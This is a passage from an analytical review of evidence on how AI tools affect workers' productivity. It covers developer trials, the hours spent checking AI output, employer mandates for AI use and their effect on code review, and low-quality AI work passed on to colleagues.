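The 2025 result is now mainly of historical interest, because AI systems have improved so much. METR began a second trial in August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why it gave an unreliable answer. In that trial, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. Many of the developers now used agents, AI systems that carry out several steps on their own.

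METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for the returning developers and by 4 percent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase for the returning developers and from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase for the new ones.

METR reports these results as changes in the time taken, so −18 and −4 percent mean that the work took less time, while the earlier +19 percent was a slowdown. The signs are easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the returning developers' estimate as essentially unchanged, although it had moved from 19 percent more time to 18 percent less.

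The true time saving was probably larger than the measured one, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

Suppose AI halves the time a developer spends on half of her work and makes no difference to the rest, saving her 25 percent overall. If she submits only the tasks where it makes no difference, the trial will find no saving. METR says a drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made developers choosier about which tasks they submitted.

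Other problems are harder to correct for. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent ran, had trouble saying how long a task had taken. Some said the finished work differed in quality or in the amount of documentation and testing, so the times with and without AI weren't always for equivalent work.

Some direct evidence indicates that AI helped more on the kind of task developers were inclined to withhold from the experiment. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a speed-up of 6 percent across the whole sample, 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 percent for the developer who gained most. These gains are far smaller than some developers' own estimates, but they cover only tasks that people were willing to do without AI.

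METR has since tried a design that doesn't ask anyone to work without AI. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times faster. Because everyone used AI, the pilot shows how much a better model helps but can't show whether either model is faster than working by hand. A computer could also measure the result in seconds, so the pilot provides little evidence about work that takes judgment to check.

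### From code written to software released

The time a developer spends on her own work doesn't include the time needed to review, combine, test and release it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) that measured output at several stages of this process. Compared with developers who didn't use AI, those who did increased their coding activity by up to 180 percent, their number of projects by 50 percent and their releases by 30 percent. AI use also led to more apps in the popular app stores, but not to a matching increase in downloads or user reviews.

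If coding activity is 2.8 times its old level and releases are 1.3 times theirs, each release now involves more than twice as much coding activity. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks, because AI helps most at the start of development and people do more of the later work. That later work includes checking, but also deciding what to build and coordinating with others, and the figures don't separate these tasks or measure hours. A team that releases 30 percent more software with the same staff has become more productive, though by much less than the increase in coding activity suggests.

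Data from software teams fit the idea that review is part of the bottleneck. *Vibe Coding* reports figures from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output.

Counting code that passes automatic tests can also exaggerate the gain. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems on which tests decide whether an AI system's fix works. According to METR's *Notes* (March 2026), the people who maintain the projects would not have accepted about half of the fixes by recent AI agents that passed those tests. Someone still has to review the passing fixes to find the unacceptable ones.

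The same uncertainty affects claims about the AI companies themselves. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, but others at METR disagree. His estimate also assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and a company would have to check the code to find out whether that is true.

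### Customer support, consulting and medicine

In some office work, AI makes people both faster and better. In a customer support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), included in Lijo's review of the published evidence, less-skilled staff resolved 30 percent more problems per hour with AI, and the quality of their work rose too. That gain accounts for the time spent reading and correcting suggestions, because it counts problems resolved rather than replies drafted. An agent can compare a suggested reply with the customer's question in a few seconds, and the customer will soon say if it doesn't work. The most skilled staff gained little or no speed, and their quality slipped slightly. Like METR's experienced developers, they may have had less to gain because they already knew the answers.

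In a writing experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023), people finished 40 percent sooner with AI and their grades were 18 percent higher. In a 2023 trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, developers who used it wrote a basic web server 56 percent sooner. They could see the automatic tests the server had to pass, so checking it meant running those tests.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) showed how much depends on the task. They gave consultants some work that GPT-4 did well, and AI cut the time by 25 percent and raised quality by at least 30 percent. They also chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting but that they knew GPT-4 handled badly. Some of the consultants with AI also got a short overview of how to prompt it. The results for this task were:

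| Group | Average time | Correct answers | Time per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% | 44 minutes |
| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% | 44 minutes |

The last column divides the time by the share of correct answers. By that measure AI saved almost no time, even before counting the time needed to find and fix the wrong answers. The consultants who had learned about prompting were the fastest and the most often wrong.

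The study measured time only until the consultants handed in their answers, so it left out the time other people would spend dealing with the wrong ones. Using the break-even calculation from the previous section, Lijo finds that AI was worth using on this task only if a client could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than the equivalent of about 48 minutes of a consultant's time, which is only slightly longer than the task took without AI.

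The consultants may have checked too little because they trusted the AI too much, or because a wrong answer in an experiment has few consequences for them. The published results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Physicians in a trial by Goh and colleagues (2025) took about two minutes longer per case with GPT-4, but they scored 6.5 percent higher on clinical reasoning. Measuring only time would miss that improvement, and a better diagnosis may be worth the extra two minutes. In a pilot study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, people with AI scored 25 percent more points on four work tasks than people without it, with no statistically significant difference in the time they took.

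### Where the saved minutes go

Workers who save time after checking don't necessarily produce more. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI in the past week reported that it cut their working time by an average of 3.8 percent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including non-users, the average saving was 1.4 percent. About half of the users reported little or no change, and a few said AI had added to their hours. Suh and Oh think the likely reasons include learning to use the tools, writing prompts and coordinating with colleagues.

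Suh and Oh also asked workers how their output had changed since they started using AI. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, practically zero. They conclude that workers mostly took the saved time as leisure during the working day. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, and 40 percent of those said they weren't yet used to the tools.

Both numbers come from the workers' own estimates. METR's developers misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. Random mistakes in two sets of answers also push the correlation between them toward zero, so the survey is weaker evidence about leisure than about the size of the saving, which is modest even by the workers' own account. The survey also doesn't cover the time of the people who received their work.

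### When checking eats the gain

GDPval's break-even point of 28 percent comes from a simple rule. If a worker redoes a failed draft from scratch, AI saves her time only when

share of drafts accepted > (time to get a draft + time to check it) / time to do the task by hand

Suppose a developer spends 3 minutes getting a fix from an AI system and 9 minutes checking it. If she knows the code and could write the fix herself in 20 minutes, she has to accept at least 60 percent of the AI's fixes to break even. If the code is new to her and the fix would take her two hours, she has to accept only 10 percent. In METR's first trial, experts working on their own projects accepted fewer than 44 percent of suggestions. The comparison is loose because a suggestion is usually smaller than a whole task, but it shows how checking can use up the time AI saves experts.

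The rule is less strict when the worker can repair a bad draft. With GDPval's times, if a repair takes half as long as doing the task by hand, the expert saves time even when every draft needs one. She spends 4.5 + 109 + 202 minutes, or about 315 instead of 404. A worker can repair a report with three wrong figures, but usually not a program built on the wrong design. The almost finished circuit in Woods's example couldn't be repaired either.

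Checking uses up the least of the time AI saves when a test, a source document or a customer can quickly show whether the output is right, as with the web server and the support replies. It uses up the most when someone has to work through the problem again to know, as with the consultants' difficult task. AI users looked faster on that task, but the time they saved was roughly the time it would have taken to get the answers right.

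## What happens to checking when an employer mandates AI use?

A worker who can choose when to use AI can avoid using it for tasks that take longer to check than to do by hand. A mandate limits that choice. Its effect on checking depends largely on what the employer measures.

### What employers demand

In April 2025 Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo that made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify". According to Fortune (2025), teams that wanted more staff first had to show why AI couldn't do the work. The memo also added questions about AI use to performance and peer reviews (Willison, 2025).

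Other employers tied AI use more directly to people's careers. The language-learning company Duolingo announced in 2025 that it would evaluate employees on their AI use (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone*). The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers that year for not adopting AI coding tools, which *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites as the strict end of the range. The consulting firm Accenture has told senior staff to show "regular adoption" of AI tools if they want a promotion, according to Radical Compliance's *The Many Risks of Mandating Employee AI Usage* (2026).

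Some employers require staff to use a certain number of tokens or log a certain amount of time on AI platforms, according to a November 2026 Washington Post report, *Why mandating AI use in the workplace can backfire*, quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, and AI companies usually charge by the token. The Star's *Companies push employees to use AI* (June 2026) described large employers wavering between urging staff to use AI and restricting it to control computing costs.

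### Meeting a usage quota

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. More employees tried the assistant for the first time, but many submitted just enough queries to reach 200, and 31 percent of queries repeated earlier ones or had nothing to do with work. The company then revised its incentives and halved the target to 100. Its branches made the change at different times, which allowed the researchers to compare them. Queries fell by 30 percent, and repeated or off-task queries made up about nine-tenths of the drop. Useful queries changed little, and sales staff sold 7 percent more per month.

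Gong and colleagues measured queries and sales rather than checking, but a quota also gives workers a reason to check less. The developer in the earlier example can write a fix by hand in 20 minutes, or get one from an AI system in 3 minutes and check it in 9. If half of the AI's fixes are good enough and she redoes the rest by hand, each fix takes 3 + 9 + 0.5 × 20 = 22 minutes on average, 2 minutes longer than without AI. If a quota makes her use AI anyway, skipping the check saves her 17 minutes per fix compared with writing it by hand, but half of her fixes will be faulty. She could also write the fix herself and send the assistant a pointless question to raise her count. That wastes money and misleads her employer, but it does less harm to the people who use her code than unchecked fixes would.

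*Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that people feel this pressure even when AI slows them down, and that employees are lying to their managers about how much it has helped. The developers in METR's study overestimated their time savings even without a reason to lie, so an employer that bases its next target on staff reports could easily set it too high.

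### A target of twice the output

An employer can also mandate a result and expect staff to reach it with AI. He et al. followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer emailed the engineers in June 2025 with a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. Because the company paid for unlimited use of commercial AI coding tools and encouraged experiments, He et al. treat their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

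The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used AI tools and how heavily. The researchers used *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change over time in a group that got a tool with the change in a group that did not. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after she starts using AI, while colleagues whose AI use did not change go from 20 to 24 over the same months. Her output grew by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is an increase by a factor of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25. Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers counted time from each person's start.

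Simply comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before they used AI. The method instead assumes that, without AI, adopters' output would have followed the same trend as their colleagues'. The two trends were similar before adoption, which supports the assumption, but it would still fail if eager developers changed how they worked in the same month they adopted AI.

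Average output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. He and colleagues attribute a factor of about 1.5 to each developer's own use of AI. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and the rest of that gain grew with the amount of AI-written code the developer had accumulated. The remaining increase came in early 2026, for all developers at once. Better models may have caused some of it, but so may other changes at the company. AI's full contribution is therefore a factor between about 1.5 and 2.09.

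Even the lower figure is uncertain. When the researchers treated adoption as a single step and ignored the later growth, their main method gave a gain of 22 percent. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave 14 and 18 percent, and neither was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. By 2026 few people had still not adopted, and their output was rising too.

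Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, though it gave them a reason to, as the quota gave people a reason to make pointless queries. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell. Pull requests for features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. The extra code was therefore probably real work, but these checks don't measure its value.

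### Where the reviews went

At this company, someone other than the author normally reviewed a change before it was merged. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent, overtaking human review within months of the mandate.

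The number of pull requests also grew, so these percentages don't show how the amount of reviewing changed. For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, there were 310 by April 2026, and the last two columns below apply the shares to those numbers. A *silent approval* is a review that accepts a change without a written comment.

| Human review | Share before | Share, April 2026 | Number before | Number, April 2026 |
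|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on 65 pull requests instead of 39, but the number of reviewers grew almost as fast. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have kept doing as much close reviewing as they could manage and let the rest through with less scrutiny or none. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, and pull requests also got larger.

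Silent approvals roughly tripled while the reviewing staff grew by half, so the average time spent on each one probably fell. Some may still have followed a careful reading, since a reviewer can read a good change closely and have nothing to add.

The result resembles Bartolucci and Vivo's queue, where a longer line of waiting drafts makes it rational to review only the riskier ones. The wait grew at first, and at its peak in 2025 the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took about 66 hours or more from first commit to merge. It then fell, mainly because more changes bypassed close human review, some through a system of AI review and automatic approval. Among changes that still received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took 63 hours or more before the surge, about 114 at their peak and about 73 in 2026.

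Changes that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to merging than the same author's other changes of similar size. They drew about 9 percent more human comments but no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues think this shows that reviewers engaged more with the code, though AI-written changes may also have been harder in ways the data don't capture.

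### What a flat revert rate can show

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, stayed flat and even declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. If weaker review had let many more serious faults into the product, developers would probably have had to undo more changes. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes more often. Within a week of merging one, a developer was about 5 percentage points more likely than after other changes to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code, but also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature there. The developers were busier in general rather than especially busy fixing mistakes.

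This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it leaves several kinds of harm uncounted. A revert appears in the data only if somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the whole change. Developers often write a fix instead, and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall. Without the company's issue tracker, the researchers couldn't tell whether those fixes addressed old defects or new ones. Code that works but is needlessly complicated may cause no reverts and still slow down everyone who edits it later. The data also don't include incidents that affected customers.

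The number of faults can also rise while the rate stays flat. If 2 of every 100 changes go badly wrong, a company that merges 100 changes has two failures, and one that merges 310 has about six. Customers experience the extra failures, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much more useful software they also get.

Flat reverts also don't show that human review was unnecessary. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, or the human reviews that disappeared may never have caught many. Review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team, and the harm from losing that isn't visible until somebody has to change code that nobody else understands.

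The company's target measured none of this. A pull request adds one to the count whether a colleague studied it for an hour, approved it without comment or never opened it. Any review that delays a merge lowers the month's figure, so lighter review improves it. The count also left out reviewers' time and the cost of the tools. Spending on one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and more than tenfold per pull request. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and to decide in advance which changes may skip human review.

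### Pressure without time to learn

Checking well requires knowing where a particular tool tends to fail, and that takes time to learn. Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, interviewed 54 developers at a large software company that promoted AI heavily. The developers were 27 pairs of teammates, each with one frequent and one infrequent user of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Over eight weeks, the frequent users had typically used it on 33 days and the infrequent users on five or six.

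Many developers said that managers expected faster work because the tools were available. Tighter deadlines then left developers no time to learn to use the tools well, so they fell back on methods they already knew and didn't get the expected gain. Miller and colleagues call this the *productivity pressure paradox*. One developer called it a chicken-and-egg problem, since better prompting might save time but takes time to learn. Developers found it useful when colleagues demonstrated AI on a task the team often did, and when employers set aside days for learning.

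The paradox rests on interviews with volunteers at a single company in 2025, and the researchers say the interviews don't establish cause and effect. Results at the software company with the doubling target are consistent with the paradox, since output barely changed when the target was announced and rose as developers used the tools more. But the developers had ten months and an unlimited tool budget, and results from one company with such favourable conditions can't show what would have happened under worse ones.

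The developers in these interviews could still go back to working by hand. A strict quota removes that option, so a worker who is short of time may check less. Suppose, in Lijo's model of checking, that a deadline makes each of the assistant's minutes worth three times as much to her as a minute someone else loses to an error. With his numbers and an AI error rate of 10 percent, the checking time that is best for her falls from about 12 minutes to 7, and the share of drafts that go out with an error rises from 0.85 to 2.6 percent. This happens even though she still cares about the client, knows the error rate exactly and checks as skilfully as before.

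Staff can also face more checking and tighter deadlines at the same time. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a preliminary study of software professionals, participants reported that checking and correcting AI code sometimes took more effort than doing the task without AI. The belief that AI had made them faster could still lead to expectations of more output and shorter timelines.

Requiring people to use AI may also make them less willing to take care. Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford and two colleagues interviewed 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services firm. Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* reports that employees required to use AI felt their work had lost its meaning and became less motivated to learn new skills. According to the Washington Post's account of the research, mandates may raise productivity in the short term, but employees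 later tend to feel devalued and disengaged, and then look for ways to meet the requirement without thinking. This disengagement can easily make checking worse, because a careless check looks the same as a careful one until an error surfaces.

The researchers also spent nearly two years observing two similar divisions of the law firm that had the same AI tool for drafting contracts. One manager presented it to paralegals as a way to work faster. The other asked which tasks bored them and what they had always wanted time to do. Paralegals in the second division used the tool 58 percent more and experimented with it 70 percent more. Those paralegals also received training, weekly lunches to share what they had learned, and time to explore, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the manager's message from the effect of this support. It also measured how much paralegals used the tool,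 not how well they checked its drafts.

Output at the software company kept rising for ten months, which doesn't look like disengagement. But silent approvals also rose, and the data don't show whether reviewers had stopped caring or had run out of time.

### When unchecked work reaches colleagues

In September 2026, about a year and a half after his memo, Lütke complained that Shopify employees were sending each other AI-generated emails and code they hadn't examined, which he called "slop grenades". Osmonbekov reports that, according to Lütke, colleagues then had to review work the sender hadn't really read. Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, retreated from his 2025 announcement. In May 2026 he said a company might find that 20 percent of 1,000 AI-written stories for language learners were "pure slop".

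Survey evidence suggests that employers' encouragement of AI use contributes to workslop. In 2026, BetterUp Labs, the research arm of a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 962 American desk workers. More than half admitted to sending workslop, and it was more common among people whose organisations encouraged AI use. Those organisations probably also have more people using AI, so the difference doesn't show that encouragement made anyone less careful.

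Some managers have responded by restricting AI. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the head of a recruiting company who banned AI-written internal messages. It also covers experiments led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. The supervisors knew whether the employee had used AI but did not judge the quality of the work. They trusted 68 percent of employees who hadn't used AI and 24 percent of those who had.

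An employee under a mandate may therefore benefit from showing AI use to whoever tracks it while hiding it from the people who read the work. Hiding it makes checking harder, because readers who don't know a figure came from an AI system have less reason to look it up.

### What mandates achieve

Many workers use a helpful tool too little, and a mandate can change that. The software company reached its target two months early. The announcement had little direct effect on output, but it led most developers to start using Claude Code. In the nine months after adoption, the heaviest users came to produce about three times as much as before, average users gained between 5 and 26 percent, and light users gained nothing. Part of this difference probably exists because productive developers generate more AI code by doing more work. Still, the pattern suggests that an employer who wants large gains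 has to get people past occasional use.

Employees may keep using an AI tool after a mandate ends. Sales staff at a large online education company in China made little use of an algorithm that helped them match prospective students with teachers for a trial class. Researchers from several universities, working with the company, temporarily made its use compulsory so that they could evaluate it fairly. According to the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school, they were surprised to find that staff kept using it after the requirement ended. In Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*, the researchers argue that compulsory use helps employees see a tool's benefits and learn to use it productively.

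The sales staff chose from teachers the algorithm suggested and could soon see whether a family signed up after the trial class, so a few weeks of compulsory use could teach them how far to trust it. Many people who work with AI drafts don't get feedback that quickly. A lawyer or financial analyst may wait years to learn that a draft was wrong, so a trial period of the same length would teach them much less.

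## Who ends up doing the checking, and how many hours does it take?

Any checking a worker skips falls to the next person who uses her draft. That person may be a colleague, a manager, a senior specialist, or someone outside the firm, such as a volunteer, a client or a judge. Several companies have surveyed workers about the hours they spend checking. The averages range from about four to nearly thirteen hours a week, largely because the companies asked different people about different activities.

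### The user's own hours

In December 2025 and January 2026, Glean, which sells AI assistants to businesses, surveyed 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. Workers said AI saved them roughly 11 hours a week, but they also spent 6.4 hours a week on what Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* calls "botsitting". They spent 2.3 of those hours giving the AI context it lacked, such as which of several files was the latest, 2.2 supervising its output and 1.7 debugging its mistakes. Checking and correcting therefore took about 3.9 hours a week.

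Zapier, which sells automation software, commissioned a survey of 1,100 American AI users at companies with at least 250 employees. *Most workers spend 3+ hours per week cleaning up AI workslop* (Boulette, 2026) reports that respondents spent an average of 4.5 hours a week revising or redoing AI output. The average was 5 hours in engineering, IT and data jobs and 3 hours in sales and customer support. Even so, 92 percent said AI made them more productive.

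The highest figure comes from Sage, an accounting software company that paid the research firm IDC to survey 2,275 senior finance staff in February 2026. According to Sage's press release, *Finance Leaders say AI ROI is being eroded by trust gaps* (2026), finance professionals spend nearly 13 hours a week reconstructing, validating and defending AI outputs. Forty-eight percent spend 15 hours or more, and 19 percent spend 30 or more.

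These numbers are only just consistent. Even if the 19 percent spend exactly 30 hours and the next 29 percent exactly 15, the lowest values their answers allow, they contribute about 10 hours to the average. The other 52 percent must then average less than six hours. The total is also surprising because 62 percent of the organisations still run their finance work manually or with fixed rules. Some respondents may have answered for their whole team, or counted reviews of the accounts that they would have done without AI. The share of respondents in North America also differs between sources. It is 63 percent in the press release but 46 percent (1,045 of 2,275) in IDC's own brief on the survey, *The Emerging Economics of Agentic AI in the Finance Function* (Permenter and Bindels, 2026).

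Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* compares Sage's survey with several others. The document software company Foxit found that executives believed AI saved them 4.6 hours a week, but they spent 4 hours 20 minutes checking its output, for a net gain of 16 minutes. Other users reported saving 3.6 hours and spending 3 hours 50 minutes on review, a net loss of 14 minutes. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, estimated that correcting, clarifying and rewriting poor output uses up 37 percent of the time AI saves.

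| Who paid | Who answered | What the hours include | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glean | 6,000 computer-based workers in three countries | Supplying context, supervising, debugging | 6.4 |
| Zapier | 1,100 AI users at larger American companies | Revising or redoing output | 4.5 |
| Sage | 2,275 senior finance staff | Reconstructing, validating and defending output | Nearly 13 |
| Foxit | Executives and other users in the US and UK | Validating or reviewing output | 4.3 and 3.8 |

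The sponsors sell products to people with this problem. Glean's software supplies company context, Zapier's can route AI output through approvals, and Sage markets AI whose answers users can trace. The figures may still be accurate, but each company decided which hours to count, and its choice tends to match its product. Glean included time spent supplying context, and Sage included time spent explaining answers to other people.

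By workers' own account in Glean's figures, their net time saved could be anywhere between 4.6 and 11 hours. The low end subtracts the 6.4 hours they spend fixing AI output from the 11 hours they say it saves them. But they may already have allowed for the fixing time in the 11 hours, and then subtracting it counts it twice. Their estimates may also be wrong, as they were for the developers in METR's first trial, who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

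The surveys also don't compare AI-assisted work with work done by hand. People revise their own drafts, recheck figures and explain their conclusions to colleagues whether or not they use AI. Checking AI output adds to their workload only to the extent that it takes longer than those tasks would have taken anyway.

Spending more hours on clean-up doesn't necessarily mean that AI is working badly. In Zapier's survey, workers whose employers had trained them to use AI spent five hours a week on clean-up, while untrained workers spent two. Yet 94 percent of the trained workers said AI made them more productive, compared with 69 percent of the untrained. Boulette attributes this to trained workers using AI more often and for more important work.

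A short checking time may mean that nobody checked. In Glean's survey, 41 percent of workers said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work that they couldn't explain if asked. A colleague may later have to spend the hours they saved by not checking.

### What colleagues receive

In August and September 2025, BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers about workslop. According to *Is AI-generated 'workslop' to blame for a lack of productivity gains?* (Nolan, 2025), 40 percent said they had received some in the past month. Just under half of it passed between peers. Eighteen percent of respondents had received it from people who report to them, and 16 percent from managers or others above them. Managers received it more often than other staff (54 versus 38.5 percent). In later surveys that ran until March 2026, BetterUp found that 44 percent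 of Canadian desk workers had received workslop in the past month.

Recipients said each incident took them nearly two hours. Using the time and the salaries that workers reported, the researchers put the cost at $186 a month per person. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* explains how this becomes a widely quoted annual loss of $9 million for a company with 10,000 employees. The $186 applies only to the 40 percent who receive workslop, so the sum is

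4,000 people × $186 × 12 months = $8.9 million

Most of BetterUp's $8.9 million isn't an added cost. In *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"*, BetterUp says an incident took 1 hour 51 minutes, about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work without AI. Only about 18 percent of the time is therefore extra, which comes to $34 of the $186 and $1.6 million of the $8.9 million. BetterUp calls the $8.9 million a minimum because it leaves out damaged relationships and staff who resign.

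That wording implies that the 91 minutes moved from the sender to the recipient. But Alex Liebscher, a BetterUp researcher, says in AB magazine that recipients spent about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. This could mean that the recipient would have spent 91 minutes on the document anyway, reading it, commenting and fixing ordinary flaws. On the first reading, the recipient loses almost two hours and the sender gains up to an hour and a half. On the second, the recipient loses 20 minutes, and the company may save time overall if the sender saved more than that.

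Shifting work to a colleague can cost the company money even when the work takes the same number of hours. If the sender earns $30 an hour and her manager earns $60, moving 91 minutes of work from her to him costs the company about $45 more in pay, plus her pay for the time she spent prompting. He may also have the least time to spare. But a specialist who receives a poor draft might finish the job faster than the sender could have, which would save time.

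The estimates have the same weaknesses as the surveys on checking hours, since respondents had to remember how long an incident took and guess how long the work would have taken without AI. They also decided for themselves what counted as workslop, so they might have included unhelpful reports that colleagues wrote without AI.

Senders damage their own reputations. About half of the recipients thought the sender less creative, capable and reliable than before, and 42 percent thought the sender less trustworthy. Nearly a third said they would be less likely to want to work with that person again. *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) describes an engineer who resented his team so much over critical bugs in AI-written code that he left with two days' notice.

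Niederhoffer and colleagues, two of whom work at BetterUp, mainly blame managers for giving vague instructions to people who already have too much to do. In their survey, 41 percent said leaders had encouraged them to use AI without explaining in detail how. Overloaded senders have a reason to pass work on to colleagues, and the survey suggests many know they are doing it. One in ten said at least half of the AI-generated work they sent was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality.

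### Senior developers as reviewers

In software, experienced developers review changes before a project accepts them, so unchecked work goes to senior people by design. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the load per reviewer doubled after the employer set a target of doubling output. An earlier study looked for the same shift in projects that anyone can contribute to.

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studies open-source projects owned by Microsoft. In June 2021 GitHub released a preview of its coding assistant Copilot that officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript, but not others such as C and Java. The paper follows 1,699 contributors for a year before and a year after the release, and uses difference-in-differences to compare those who worked in supported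 languages with those who didn't.

The least active quarter of contributors submitted 17.7 percent more pull requests after the Copilot preview. The most active quarter reviewed 6.5 percent more pull requests and made 19 percent fewer commits (saved changes to the code). Projects in languages Copilot supported also needed 2.4 percent more follow-up commits to get the same number of pull requests accepted. Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot made it easier for less experienced people to contribute and left the experts with more code to check.

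The extra reviewing seems too small to explain the fall in commits on its own. Before the preview, a core contributor in the data averaged 166 reviews and 976 commits a year. A 6.5 percent rise is about 10 more reviews a year, and a 19 percent fall is about 185 fewer commits, so each extra review would have had to displace about 18 commits. Core contributors also didn't submit significantly fewer pull requests relative to everyone else, so they may have done similar work in fewer commits.

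The evidence on reviewing is weak. In the main comparison, the difference between core and other contributors was significant only at the 10 percent level. The researchers couldn't see who used Copilot, so they inferred it from the programming language. For most of the period, access was limited mainly to Microsoft and GitHub staff and people who maintained popular projects, so some of the occasional contributors may not have had the tool. The 2021 Copilot was also far weaker than current coding agents, so the study is best read as an early sign of the direction of change.

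Five years later, reviewers described a heavier load. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company where AI tools are widely available. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft. The median respondent reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews, which is 15 to 25 percent of a 40-hour week.

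People who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding also said whether they now met various problems more or less often. Between 242 and 317 people answered each question, and those who saw no change make up the rest of each row.

| Problem for the reviewer | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
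| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| A poorly explained change took extra time to understand | 42% | 25% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

The last row shows the opposite pattern, probably because AI systems write fuller descriptions than busy developers do. A good description used to be some evidence that the author understood the change, but reviewers now get better descriptions from authors who more often cannot answer questions about them.

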